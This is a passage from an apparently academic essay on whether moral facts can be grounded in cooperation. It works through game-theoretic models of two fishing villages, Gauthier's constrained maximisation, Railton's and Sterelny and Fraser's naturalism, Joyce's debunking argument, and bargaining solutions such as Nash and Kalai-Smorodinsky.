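The villages have a better reason to keep the season if they will face the same choice next year. Suppose that after each spring there is a probability *d* that they will share the lake for another. Each village's policy is to keep the season until the other breaks it, and to fish every spring after that.

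A village that always keeps the season can expect

3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*).

A village that cheats now gets 5 this year and 1 in every later year, which comes to

5 + *d* + *d*² + … = 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Keeping the season is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *d*) + *d*, which simplifies to

*d* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A village that cheats gains 2 once and then loses 2 in every later year. When *d* is 0.5, the villages can expect one more year on average, so the gain and the loss are equal. When *d* is 0.9, they can expect nine more years, so a village that cheats gains 2 and loses 18.

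Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium among completely selfish agents, without police or moral feeling. Among other things, this requires that each village can find out whether the other cheated, and that neither knows which spring will be the last. If they did know, nothing would deter them from cheating in the final spring. Since both would cheat then, good behaviour in the spring before would earn no reward, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier spring, so they would cheat from the first.

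Repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation either. If one village will fish every spring whatever happens, the other does best to fish too, so permanent overfishing is also an equilibrium.

The reason for keeping the rule also lasts only as long as the relationship. If the market villagers secretly plan to move to the city next summer, *d* is zero for them, and they should fish this spring.

### Hobbes's Foole

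Thomas Hobbes discusses someone who would advise the villagers to do just that, whom he calls the "Foole". In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argues that people without a government live in a state of war, and that they can escape it by making agreements, or "covenants", in which they give up some of their freedom to harm one another. Justice, for Hobbes, is keeping these covenants. The Foole says in his heart that there is no such thing as justice, and thinks it reasonable to make or break agreements, whichever serves him better.

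Hobbes answers that the Foole is taking a bad risk. People need allies to survive, and a group will take in a known covenant-breaker only by mistake, so he can't reasonably rely on such mistakes for his safety.

Hobbes also relies on a sovereign who punishes cheats. *Cooperative Capital Contractarianism* (Davis, 2017) illustrates how this works with two pie sellers at a fair. If both stick to an agreed price, each earns $500. If only one undercuts that price, the cheat earns $800 and the honest seller $200. If both undercut it, each earns $250. But if an association of bakers imposes a $600 fine for undercutting, a cheat is left with at most $200, so both sellers keep to the price.

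The penalty has to be large and likely enough to outweigh the temptation to undercut. Davis imagines that undercutting would bring one seller ten million dollars, with a 25 percent chance of ten years in jail. Some people would take that bet, and Hobbes's Foole would say they should. Hobbes can reply that such chances are rare and that people misjudge their odds of escaping punishment. That is probably true, but it gives people more reason to be careful than to be just.

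### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

Gauthier wanted to answer the Foole without relying on a sovereign. According to *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained* (Esmaeili, 2021), he begins by arguing that someone who joins a common plan without intending to carry it out has not really agreed to it. The Foole could accept this and still ask why he should ever really agree to anything.

Gauthier's main answer is to assess dispositions instead of single choices. A *straightforward maximiser*, such as the Foole, always does whatever serves him best given what he expects the others to do. A *constrained maximiser* does her part in a shared plan if she expects the others to do theirs and if the result will be nearly fair and nearly as good as they could all achieve. She keeps her word even when she could cheat without later consequences. With people she expects to cheat, she behaves like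 a straightforward maximiser, so they can't easily exploit her.

She won't accept just any terms that beat having no cooperation at all, because others would then offer her as little as they could. (Gauthier has a separate theory of how people should divide the gains.)

Suppose exploiting someone is worth 1, mutual cooperation 2/3, mutual defection 1/3, and being exploited 0. If nobody can tell which disposition others have, straightforward maximisers do better than constrained maximisers. They get 1 from each cooperator they meet, while a constrained maximiser would get 2/3, and both get 1/3 from everyone else.

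If everyone can see each other's disposition, the result reverses. Constrained maximisers get 2/3 by cooperating with one another. Straightforward maximisers, such as the Foole, never get more than 1/3 because constrained maximisers refuse to make agreements with them.

### How well people must read one another

Real people are neither completely transparent nor completely opaque. Gauthier calls them "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions with more success than guesswork but without certainty. Whether constraint pays then depends on three probabilities:

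- *r* is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.
- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one will fail to spot him while he spots her, so that he exploits her.

Everyone starts from the 1/3 that comes from not cooperating. A constrained maximiser gains another 1/3 when she meets someone like herself and they recognise each other, which happens with probability *rp*. She loses her 1/3 when a straightforward maximiser fools her, which happens with probability (1 − *r*)*q*. Her expected payoff is

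1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3.

A straightforward maximiser gains 2/3 when he meets a constrained maximiser and fools her, which happens with probability *rq*. His expected payoff is

1/3 + 2*rq*/3.

Hers is larger when *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* > 2*rq*, which is the same as

*p*/*q* > (*r* + 1)/*r*.

This agrees with the general condition that Esmaeili takes from Gauthier. Writing *u*″ for the value of cooperation and *u*′ for the value of non-cooperation, *p*/*q* must exceed

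(1 − *u*′)/(*u*″ − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*u*′/[*r*(*u*″ − *u*′)].

With *u*″ = 2/3 and *u*′ = 1/3, the first term is 2 and the second is (1 − *r*)/*r*, so their sum is (*r* + 1)/*r*.

| Share of constrained maximisers (*r*) | *p*/*q* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 90% | about 2.1 |

In a population divided equally between constrained and straightforward maximisers, if constrained maximisers recognise each other 60 percent of the time and straightforward ones fool them 20 percent of the time, *p*/*q* is exactly 3 and both types have an expected payoff of 0.4. If straightforward maximisers fool them only 10 percent of the time, the expected payoffs are about 0.42 for constrained maximisers and 0.37 for straightforward ones. At 30 percent, they are about 0.38 and 0.43, so the Foole is right that cheating can be rational.

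Istrate cites an experiment by Fischbacher and colleagues in which 30 to 40 percent of players in a game about contributing to a common fund cared only about their own payoffs. If all the others were constrained maximisers, *p*/*q* would have to exceed about 2.4 to 2.7. But some of the others may have contributed out of kindness, and a kind person who keeps giving to cheats is not a constrained maximiser.

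The share *r*, which the calculation treats as given, also depends on what people choose. If *p*/*q* is 5 everywhere, constrained people do better than unconstrained people when more than a quarter of the population is constrained, and worse when fewer are. If people tended to copy whichever type did better, a society that started above a quarter would move towards general cooperation, while one that started below would lose what cooperation it had. Two equally rational societies could therefore end up with opposite dispositions because they started with different shares of constrained people.

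Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, raises a related objection. He improves Gauthier's model by including cases in which cooperators exploit one another by accident, but argues that the defence of constraint works only for a single rational chooser who joins a population of simple rule-followers. But Gauthier wanted to show what is rational when everyone chooses rationally.

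### From the disposition to the act

Even if it pays to be a constrained maximiser, someone who has become one will sometimes be able to cheat safely. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh distinguishes Gauthier's claim that it is rational to acquire this disposition from his claim that it is rational to act on it once acquired. The second claim doesn't obviously follow from the first.

Davis reports that Gauthier compares keeping an agreement with carrying out a threat that has failed. Suppose the market village announces that it will ram any boat that fishes in the spawning months, even though ramming would wreck its own boats too. If everyone believes this and stays away, the village has gained by being disposed to ram. But suppose a shrine boat comes out anyway, in the last spring before the market villagers leave the lake for good. If they ram it, they will lose a boat and gain nothing.

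Most people would say that the market villagers should let the boat go, even if it made sense for them to be people who wouldn't. Anyone who thinks this about threats needs a reason to think differently about promises. Otherwise Gauthier has shown that it is in people's interest to be disposed to keep agreements, without showing that someone with that disposition has a reason to keep a particular agreement.

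### Pretending to cooperate

The most common objection to Gauthier is that an agent would gain even more by *seeming* constrained without being so. Hume had already described such a person, the "sensible knave", who follows the rules in general and takes advantage of the exceptions.

Davis calls someone who follows the knave's strategy a "momentary straightforward maximiser". This person lives as a constrained maximiser until an opportunity comes to cheat without consequences. Davis compares this type with constrained and straightforward maximisers in a prisoner's dilemma where both suspects get 4 years in prison if they stay silent and 16 if they both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets 20. With equal numbers of each type, the constrained maximiser can expect about 13.3 years, the straightforward one 16, and the momentary one about 10.7. The momentary type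 does even better as the number of real cooperators grows.

Davis thinks this would happen even if everyone's type were transparent, because the pretender has behaved like a constrained maximiser all his life. But Gauthier's argument is about dispositions, and this man has always been disposed to cheat when it was safe. If people could see that, they would have refused to deal with him from the start. Davis's example does show that Gauthier's argument works only if people can see more than past behaviour, which is usually the only evidence they have.

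Gauthier replies that if people often fall for pretenders, they have failed to develop the ability to detect insincerity. As they improve, *q* falls and constraint becomes more advantageous. Pinker describes how evolution might have produced such an improvement. People prefer generous partners, so appearing generous is an advantage. Others then get better at spotting fakes, until the surest way to seem generous is to be generous. Keeping up a pretence for years in front of neighbours and relatives is hard, and one slip may expose it.

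The reply is strongest against people who cheat often. But the knave may need to cheat only once, for a very large prize, and until then he has only an intention to hide. Pinker himself expects the contest between fakes and detectors to leave room for both outright cheats, who exploit unwary people in one-off encounters, and grudging cooperators, who do no more than they have to.

Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, propose translucency as an explanation for why people in experiments often cooperate in games like the prisoner's dilemma when cheating would earn them more. They assume that a player thinks the other might detect a switch to cheating, for instance by sensing his guilt. This assumption reproduces many of the patterns in how people play, which suggests that people behave as if others might see through them. But Gauthier's condition depends on how often others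 really do, and the study doesn't measure that.

The extreme case is in Plato's *Republic*, where a shepherd finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Since nobody can catch him, Gauthier's calculation gives him no reason to become a constrained maximiser. Gauthier replies that a truly just person has come to care about justice for its own sake and would not use the ring that way. That may be so, but the shepherd isn't such a person, and becoming one would mean giving up a kingdom. A robust realist would say that he had a reason not to kill the king, with or without the ring. Gauthier can say that the killing broke a rule that people without such a ring have good reason to accept, but he would need a further argument to show that the shepherd had a reason to follow it.

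## Can moral facts be facts about what keeps cooperation going?

The shepherd's ring is a problem for Gauthier because he wanted to show that every agent has reason to be moral. Some other philosophers look for moral facts in how whole societies work, and compare how people fare under different sets of rules. They accept that such facts may give a particular shepherd no reason to do anything. They are naturalists, who think moral facts are natural facts, of the same broad kind as those that historians, psychologists and economists study.

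Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) is one of the most influential statements of the view. Railton picks out two features that would entitle us to believe in any kind of fact. The facts must hold whether or not we believe them, and they must give us feedback when we are wrong. For example, a table in a dark room is there whatever we believe, and we bump into it if we think the way is clear. Railton tries to show that facts about value also meet these conditions, starting with what is good for a single person.

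### What is good for Lonnie

Railton imagines a traveller, Lonnie, who feels wretched and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who has complete information about his body and situation, a vivid imagination, and reasons without error about how to achieve his ends. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want to want if he were about to take Lonnie's place. He would want to want clear liquids, so clear liquids are good for Lonnie and milk isn't.

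Smith's fully rational self gives advice in much the same way, but Railton doesn't need Lonnie-Plus to agree with anybody else's ideal self, because different things are good for people with different constitutions and circumstances. Railton also denies that the adviser's wishes *make* anything good. Clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his stomach, his tastes and the effects of dehydration, and Lonnie-Plus would recommend them because of those facts. Some of the facts concern Lonnie's mind and past choices, but what is good for him is no more a matter of opinion than his weight, which also depends partly on facts of that kind.

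A simple question, such as whether to drink milk or water, has a clear answer. For larger questions, Railton suggests that we could work out what a fully informed person would want by adding a few beliefs at a time, if the order doesn't affect the result. He admits this is a big "if", and Ruth's choice between the convent and the trading floor suggests that the order sometimes does matter.

Feedback works on Lonnie by trial and error. He drinks the milk and feels worse. Then he notices a familiar 7-Up sign in a shop window, drinks several bottles that day, and feels much better the next morning. After a few more trips like this he comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, perhaps without ever learning why they help. A second traveller, Tad, has the same complaint but wants clear liquids from the start, and he recovers faster. To explain the difference, we have to mention what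 was in fact good for the two men, because milk would have made Lonnie ill however sure he was that it was good for him.

### Counting everyone's interests

To explain right and wrong, Railton moves from one person's point of view to everyone's. An act or practice is right to the extent that we would rationally approve of it if we had full and vivid information and counted the interests of everyone affected equally. He calls this standard "social rationality". Like utilitarianism, it adds up how things go for people, but it counts whatever is really in their interest, which may include much more than pleasure. This requires comparing one person's interests with another's. Railton assumes that fully informed people would give fairly stable answers to questions such as whether it would matter more to be Ann and get a house or to be Ben and get a cure. He concedes that this is a rather strong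 assumption.

Railton argues that a fact about what *ought* to happen can help explain what does happen. His example is a roof that collapsed under snow because the builder used two-by-six rafters when they ought to have been two-by-eights. Here "ought" means that a roof of this design needs rafters at least that thick if it is to bear that much snow. Roofs that don't meet this standard tend to collapse, so the standard helps explain why this one did. Railton thinks that societies that depart from social rationality tend to get into trouble too.

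### How neglected interests push back

Suppose a council of boat owners runs the lake for both villages and pays the rowers in fish heads. Everyone, including the rowers, believes this is fair. But the rowers are hungry and tired. They row badly, some leave for the city, and the younger ones stop listening to the foremen. Eventually the rowers realize that no boat can leave the shore without them, and they refuse to row until the council feeds them properly. The council gives in. Ten years later, nearly everyone on the lake thinks rowers deserve a decent share of the catch.

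Railton argues that in cases like this, the trouble begins while everyone still believes the arrangement is just, and helps to explain why some of them stop believing it. People's moral beliefs alone can't fully explain the change, because its first cause was that the arrangement gave too little weight to some people's interests.

Railton claims only that neglect creates a *potential* for unrest, because people may grow up not wanting what would be good for them, or may be too scattered or too frightened to act together. Unrest becomes more likely when repression weakens, when a group gains new resources, or when its members realise that things could change. His examples include the rebellions against the feudal estates and the movements for religious freedom, the vote and collective bargaining. He adds that such rebels often have conservative aims, because the loss of some customary right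 finally moves them to act, but that they may still help to bring about a new order.

This mechanism is supposed to support Railton's standard of rightness, which counts everyone equally, but the pressure for change comes from people who can make trouble. Rowers who can stop the whole fleet may get more than an equal count would give them, while the lake's orphans get less. A historian could explain the strike by the rowers' hunger and bargaining power, without asking what an equal count would recommend. Railton knows that the mechanism favours groups that can mobilise, and says that children and future generations, who can't, depend on other people coming to treat their interests as their own. Unrest is therefore decent evidence that a society is neglecting somebody, but much weaker evidence of what it owes to everyone.

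Railton judges an arrangement by the interests of everyone it affects, counted equally, rather than by whether it causes unrest. If slaveholders kept their slaves too frightened to rebel for three hundred years, slavery would still be wrong there because of what it does to the slaves, whose interests count as much as anyone's. This explains how "slavery is wrong" could already have been true in a society with no agreed route to abolition. But the equal count of interests makes it true, without any need for cooperation or convergence.

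### What history should look like

Railton names three historical patterns that he would expect if neglected interests really do exert this pressure:

- Moral concern becomes more general. Many tribal peoples have had a single word for their own tribe and for humanity, and they did not think they owed outsiders what they owed one another. As people gathered into larger units, often through conquest, the scope of moral concern grew too, with many reversals. Most moral theorists now reject any limit short of the whole species.
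- Morality becomes more human. People once based moral principles on the will of a god, a caste's code of honour or the order of the cosmos. Almost all contemporary theorists connect them in some way with effects on human interests.
- Progress varies with the subject. Societies should do best where nearly everyone has similar interests, nearly everyone can hurt others, and the benefits of restraint are obvious even in a small group. Bans on violence, theft and promise-breaking fit this description. Societies should do worse on slavery, caste, the position of women and duties to help strangers, where power is very unequal or the gains are hard to see.

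The third pattern is the most useful as a test, because it predicts where moral views should improve early and where they should improve late. Growing generality, by contrast, could have many causes, including trade and empire. Railton makes modest claims for all three patterns. He calls his history sketchy and one-sided, and he points out that plantation slavery in the New World appeared late and lasted for centuries. He also says that his theory doesn't require history to show such trends, which protects it from counterexamples but means that the trends, if they are real, support it less. He admits that the trends would fit several closely related theories of rightness just as well as his own.

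Luco (2019), in *How Moral Facts Cause Moral Progress*, argues that moral facts are a plausible cause of some of the progress that came with democracy, the abolition of slavery and the rise of gender equality. These facts concern the impartial promotion of well-being among people who face a social dilemma, such as the prisoner's dilemma at the lake. Luco's account therefore connects an impartial standard like Railton's with the problem of cooperation. He argues that his hypothesis is credible because it is compatible with research on the evolution of moral thinking and on mass political movements. This is fairly weak support, since a rival explanation in terms of interests and power might be compatible with the same research.

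### Rules that belong to a good package

In *Evolution and Moral Realism*, Sterelny and Fraser (2017) argue that morality is about cooperation. They begin with two reasons why our ancestors might have evolved to care about norms. One is the competition for partners that Pinker also describes, which rewards people for deserving a good reputation. The other is that human groups became too complicated for people to negotiate every hunt, marriage and division of food from scratch. People came to rely on default ways of doing things and to resent anyone who departed from them, and these defaults became norms.

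These norms were not arbitrary, because some ways of living together make cooperation beneficial and others ruin it. Sterelny and Fraser think moral thinking evolved partly to track such facts. On their view, a moral maxim is true if it belongs to a near-optimal package of norms. A package is near-optimal if adopting it would help people achieve large gains from cooperation and share them in a way that keeps cooperation stable.

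At the lake, the rule against fishing in the spawning months can't do much without other rules about who keeps watch, what happens to cheats, and how to share the catch. A package of rules that produced an enormous catch but gave all of it to the market village would not count as near-optimal, because the shrine village would have no reason to keep following it. And if everyone in both villages sincerely approved of fishing all year, they would all be mistaken. Sterelny and Fraser therefore regard moral facts as stance-independent, although they depend on what people are like and how they can live together.

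Sterelny and Fraser ask that the norms be fair enough to give "almost everyone" an incentive to keep cooperating, even if the gains are unequal. This is a weaker demand than Railton's requirement that everyone's interests count equally, and it may leave some people out.

Sterelny and Fraser also doubt that there is one best package of moral norms. What works depends on the size of a group, how varied its members are and how they make a living, and there may be trade-offs between the total gain and how it is distributed. They compare moral norms with the beliefs and desires we ascribe to people. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that two different descriptions of someone's beliefs and desires can be equally legitimate, because each simplifies the person's behaviour in its own way. If two packages are equally good but contain conflicting rules, it is not obvious what we should call the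 moral truth.

Sterelny and Fraser agree with Gauthier that morality is, broadly, a form of prudence. But Gauthier asked individuals to choose a disposition, while Sterelny and Fraser think evolution has largely given us one already. We don't decide on each occasion whether to feel guilty. They borrow Dennett's word "ballistic" for this kind of commitment because, like a thrown stone, it isn't steered after release. As a result, a moral person will sometimes act against her own interests, but such cases have been rare enough for evolution to favour the disposition. This helps explain why most people are not knaves, but it does not give a knave a reason to reform.

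### From cooperation to moral belief

Even if there are facts about which norms support cooperation, those facts may not influence our moral beliefs. Sterelny and Fraser describe three ways the facts could do so.

The first is emotion. A child who shares her lunch sees that her friend is pleased and feels pleased herself, and a child who hits someone sees the tears. Experiences like these make sharing and hurting stand out as things to have rules about. Since our species was long selected for feelings that support cooperation, what repels us is likely to be something a good package would forbid. But the revulsion at racial mixing that Shaw mentioned was also a strong moral feeling, and it led people badly astray.

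People in a mixed society can also learn by seeing how life goes for those with different norms. Some have neighbours who help them in a crisis, while others are constantly exploited or caught up in feuds. Learning this way requires some idea of what norms are for, which Sterelny and Fraser think people often have. A parent who asks "What if everyone did that?" is teaching a child to judge a norm by its effect on life together.

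The third route is cultural group selection, which works even if nobody understands it. In the past, when communities were smaller and more uniform, those whose norms kept the peace and restrained selfishness were more likely to thrive, so their norms were more likely to last. But a group can also thrive by cooperating to rob its neighbours.

Other pressures work against all three. Elites promote norms that suit them, old prejudices linger, and people are rewarded for agreeing with their neighbours, whether or not the neighbours are right. Sterelny and Fraser describe a community that thinks contact with women pollutes men. A man there has good reason to avoid talking to women, and also to *believe* that talking to them is wrong, because people judge one another's moral beliefs as well as their behaviour.

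True moral beliefs bring rewards. Someone who can recognise fair and trustworthy people will choose better partners, and someone who lives by cooperative norms can improve a family, a club or a workplace even if the wider society doesn't change. Sterelny and Fraser suggest that moral beliefs may have tracked the facts better in small, fairly equal bands of foragers than in the first states, where elites had far more control. They make clear that this is a guess, but it is a reminder that moral beliefs need not become more accurate over time.

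### The example of ancient astronomy

Sterelny and Fraser compare our moral beliefs to the astronomical beliefs of people in the Mediterranean in AD 200. Those people were wrong about most of the big questions in astronomy. They thought that the sun was a planet and the earth was not, and many believed in astrology. But they could find their way by the stars, tell the time and predict the seasons. Sterelny and Fraser think our moral beliefs are also mixed up with a good deal of superstition and bad theory, but are responsive enough to real features of the world to be a useful guide.

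A practice can be useful without being responsive in this way. Perhaps burning witches brought the survivors closer together, though Sterelny and Fraser greatly doubt it. If it did, persecuting the same people for having tainted blood would have worked equally well. They argue similarly that if belief in watchful gods makes people behave better, the details of the belief hardly matter, such as whether a doorman guards the gates of heaven or somebody weighs your heart against a feather. The details did matter in astronomy, because if the length of the day had been related differently to the seasons, people's plans would have gone wrong and they would have noticed.

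This comparison lets us test a moral belief by asking whether we would have believed something different if the facts about cooperation had been different. Sterelny and Fraser apply this test to cruelty. "Do not be cruel" probably belongs to most good packages of norms. They think that people came to accept it partly because it is true, and that this partly explains why nobody now offers public executions as entertainment. They conjecture that if human psychology had allowed people to cooperate only when cruel punishments had wide support, we would have viewed cruelty differently.

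That may be right, but nobody can run the experiment, and the end of public executions could have other explanations. Passing the test also has a drawback, because if Sterelny and Fraser are right about moral truth, a maxim in favour of cruel punishment could actually have been true in the imagined world. When a reader suggested that some good packages might permit cruelty, they replied that the word "cruel" already implies a moral judgement. But they granted that if we speak more neutrally of taking pleasure in another's pain, it isn't so hard to imagine a good package that allows it, perhaps because the pleasure encourages people to punish bullies and freeloaders.

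Sterelny and Fraser defend only a partial vindication of morality. They conclude that moral thinking is "neither a well-polished mirror of social nature ...". In their view, some moral beliefs are true and caught on partly because they are true, while others are relics of prejudice or tools of exploitation. Some norms have little to do with tracking anything. They mark who belongs to the group, or they coordinate people as a dance does, where any steps will do as long as everyone follows the same ones.

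The philosopher Philip Kitcher offers a different sort of vindication. According to Sterelny, in a separate essay, Kitcher defends morality as an essential social technology, not as a device for tracking facts. A technology such as a plough can work well without being true. That isn't enough for a moral realist, whose case depends heavily on whether the three routes connect moral beliefs with the facts.

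### Joyce's objection

Richard Joyce argued in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006) that an evolutionary history of morality makes moral facts redundant. He asks us to imagine a pill that makes people believe Napoleon won the battle of Waterloo. If you learned that somebody had slipped you this pill, and you had no other grounds for the belief, you should stop being confident about who won. Joyce thinks evolution has done something similar to us. Ancestors who felt bound to keep promises and return favours cooperated more and left more descendants, and this would have happened whether or not they were really bound to do anything. The explanation is complete without moral facts. It is a debunking explanation, meaning one that accounts for a belief without supposing it to be true.

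The argument is meant to show that we have no good reason to hold our moral beliefs. It doesn't show that they are false, just as the pill doesn't show that Napoleon lost. In a later book Joyce argues that there are no moral facts. In *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality*, Jaquet (2025) finds three arguments for this in the book, from naturalism, the unreliability of moral intuitions and moral responsibility, and is persuaded by none of them. The argument from naturalism is aimed at facts outside the physical world, so it has little force against someone who thinks that moral facts are ordinary facts about social life.

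Sterelny and Fraser answer the charge of redundancy by denying that the story leaves out moral facts. It explains moral beliefs by the benefits of cooperation and the norms that secure them, and in their view facts about those benefits and norms are the moral facts. Railton defends his own theory in a similar way with an example from chemistry. Physicists can explain an atom's valence, its capacity to combine with other atoms, by the atom's structure, but nobody concluded from this that valence doesn't exist or that chemists should stop mentioning it.

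The reply works only if facts about cooperation really are moral facts, which Joyce would not accept. He thinks a moral requirement is supposed to have authority over people whatever they want, and the fact that a norm supports cooperation has no such authority over someone who doesn't care about cooperation. Sterelny and Fraser partly agree. If a moral norm, as ordinarily understood, must give everyone an overriding reason to follow it, then strictly speaking there may be no moral norms. But something fairly close to them could still exist, just as stars existed even though the ancients were wrong about them.

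Railton is more willing to give up this kind of authority. He imagines Hume's knave admitting that his conduct is unjust and adding, "But what is that to me?" The knave understands what injustice is but doesn't mind it. Railton compares moral standards with logical ones. Someone may have no good reason to spend a week resolving two contradictory beliefs about a forgotten acquaintance, but the beliefs are still contradictory. In the same way, an act can be wrong even if the person doing it has no reason to stop. Moral facts of this kind would be, in his phrase, "objective without being cosmic". Joyce and the naturalists therefore agree about much of what the world contains, but they disagree about how much of the ordinary idea of morality we can give up and still be talking about morality.

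The two sides also disagree about history, and neither has much evidence. Isserow, in *Evolutionary hypotheses and moral skepticism*, observes that debunkers have traditionally relied on a "how-possibly" story of how our moral faculties *might* have arisen, and argues that we don't know enough to choose between debunking histories and others. The same objection applies to Sterelny and Fraser. All three of their routes are plausible, but nobody knows how much of our morality came by them and how much came from conformity or the influence of elites.

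### Pettit's Erewhonians

In *The Birth of Ethics* (2018), Philip Pettit offers an account of how people could acquire moral ideas in the first place, which the other naturalists mostly leave out. He imagines a community, Erewhon, whose members can talk about the world but have no moral words. They need to rely on one another, so they benefit from making commitments. An Erewhonian who commits herself to wanting something invites others to count on her, so she has to look for features of it that will still attract her when her mood changes.

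Sometimes the Erewhonians commit themselves on behalf of others too. They then need features that appeal to people on every side, and must set aside any that harm some people or can benefit only a few. Pettit (2023) explains in *Reply to critics the birth of ethics* that they come to think of some things as "multilaterally desirable", or desirable from all points of view. He argues that this is our own idea of moral desirability, because they would use it on the same occasions and for the same purposes as we do. People who agree that something is desirable in this way mean the same thing even if their reasons differ. For example, one may favour a truce because it reduces pain and another because it secures peace.

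Pettit's account can supply a little of the authority Joyce finds missing. An Erewhonian who ignores her own commitments fails by a standard she accepted when she asked others to rely on her. But this authority comes from commitments people have made, so it would not apply to someone like the shepherd if he had never made any.

The Erewhonians would probably agree on norms of telling the truth and avoiding violence and fraud, at least in clear cases where following the norm requires no exceptional sacrifice. They might still weigh considerations differently, and Pettit accepts that this could prevent full convergence. One critic, Adam Lerner, pointed to the deep disagreements about abortion, euthanasia and the death penalty. He doubted that people could agree beforehand on what counts as a distorting influence, since their views on these questions are likely to determine what they regard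 as distorted. Pettit concedes that they could not list the distorting influences in advance. Instead, they have a practice of looking, case by case, for whatever might be preventing agreement, and he claims only that people who share this practice need not despair of settling some of their differences.

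## Is there one best set of rules, and can a society get there?

Pettit's Erewhonians would probably agree that fraud is wrong but could find it much harder to agree on how to share a catch. Many divisions would leave all of them better off than no agreement. If moral truth depends on what makes cooperation worthwhile for everyone, a convergence theorist has to explain which of these divisions is right, or why it doesn't matter that there are several.

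### The folk theorem

When the two villages share the lake year after year, keeping the closed season can be an equilibrium, but so can much less equal arrangements. Suppose the shrine village always keeps the season, while the market village keeps it one spring and fishes the next. With the same scores as before, the market village averages 4 a year and the shrine village 1.5. The shrine villagers may well resent this, but their village would get only 1 a year if the arrangement collapsed and both villages fished every spring.

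Suppose again that the chance of another year together is 0.9 and that any breach ends all restraint. In a spring when both villages are supposed to keep the season, the shrine village can expect about 15.8 in total from complying and 14 from cheating. In a spring when the market village is entitled to fish, the shrine village's figures are about 14.2 and 10. Neither village ever gains by cheating, so the lopsided arrangement is stable. An arrangement that favours the shrine village in the same way is just as stable.

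Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem, because they all knew it before anyone published a proof. Roughly, if the players are likely enough to meet again and can see what the others did, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, as long as it gives each player more on average than the minimum the others could hold her to. At the lake that minimum is 1, so the market village could fish in anything less than two thirds of the closed seasons. Isufi, Poje and colleagues (*Prismal view of ethics*, 2022) add that which equilibrium people reach depends sensitively on their environment, and that either extortion or generosity can come to dominate a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

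Ruling out wasteful sets of rules doesn't narrow the choice much. In the lopsided arrangement, no change could help the shrine village without making the market village worse off, so that arrangement is as efficient as the equal one. Asking "What if everyone did that?" can also leave more than one answer. Istrate describes a game in which two people each get 5 if both choose the first option or both choose the third. If one picks the first and the other the third, they get 1 and 2, which is worse for both than any other combination of choices.

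### Dividing a tonne of fish

Suppose Ann and Ben have landed a tonne of fish together, and both get nothing unless they agree on how to divide it before it rots. Ann's utility equals her share, *x*, so every kilo is worth the same to her. Ben's utility is √(1 − *x*), the square root of his share, so each extra kilo is worth less to him than the last. These numbers represent how the two choose between gambles. Ann would prefer a guaranteed share to a coin toss for the whole catch if the share were more than a half, and Ben would if his were more than a quarter.

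The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* notes that bargaining problems like this one have been important to philosophers who justify moral and political orders by agreement. John Nash introduced two approaches to these problems. In one, he listed conditions that a reasonable solution should meet and proved that only one rule meets them all. The rule is to maximize the product of the two gains. Here the product is *x*√(1 − *x*), which is largest when Ann gets two thirds.

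Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, each person gets the same fraction of the most they could get. The whole catch would be worth 1 to either of them, so *x* = √(1 − *x*), and Ann gets about 0.618 of the catch. Gauthier's theory of bargaining gives the same result for two people. He imagined each person starting with the largest possible claim and then conceding part of it, and he thought rational bargainers would make the largest concession, as a fraction of the claim, as small as possible. Ann and Ben would each concede about 38 percent of their claims.

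A utilitarian would maximize the sum of the two utilities by giving Ann fish until the next kilo would be worth as much to Ben as to her. That happens when she has three quarters of the fish.

| Rule | Ann's share | Ben's share | Ann's share if we double her utility scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of fish | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.382 | 0.618 |
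| Equal utility | 0.618 | 0.382 | 0.390 |
| Largest sum of utilities | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.938 |

The last column shows what each rule assumes about comparing people's welfare. Doubling all of Ann's utility numbers doesn't change her choices between gambles, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the weather. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions also stay the same, because they don't depend on comparing Ann's utility with Ben's. But because each fish now appears to do Ann more good, the equal-utility rule gives her much less and the utilitarian rule gives her much more. These two rules make sense only if we have a common unit for measuring how much good the fish do each person. Railton also needed such comparisons, and he admitted that this was a strong assumption.

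Not comparing people's welfare has a drawback. If Ben felt about fish as Ann does, the Nash solution would split the catch equally, so he loses a sixth of the catch because he is reluctant to gamble. He may be reluctant because he is poor and a bad day would leave his children hungry. Many people would say that his poverty entitles him to more fish, but a rule that never compares his welfare with Ann's can't account for it.

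The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions differ in which possible divisions affect the result. Suppose Ann's cart can hold only two thirds of the catch. The Nash solution still gives her two thirds, since the cart rules out only divisions that she and Ben would have rejected anyway. But the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution reduces her share from 0.618 to about 0.481, because the most she could get has fallen. It seems reasonable both to ignore options that nobody would have chosen and to give a smaller claim to someone who can use less. No rule that meets Nash's other conditions can satisfy both principles in every case.

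People who follow different reasonable rules may fail to cooperate at all. If Ann believes in the Nash solution and Ben believes in Kalai-Smorodinsky, she will ask for 0.667 of the catch and he will ask for 0.382. That is about 5 percent more fish than there is, and if neither gives way, the whole catch rots. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* raises this possibility for future AI systems that follow incompatible bargaining norms, and compares it with the disagreements about fairness that have held up international climate policy.

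### Stags and hares

Even if everyone agreed on the best arrangement, they might be unable to reach it. In his *Discourse on Inequality*, Rousseau described men hunting a deer, any of whom would leave his post if a hare came within reach. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) treats the game based on this story as a prototype of the social contract.

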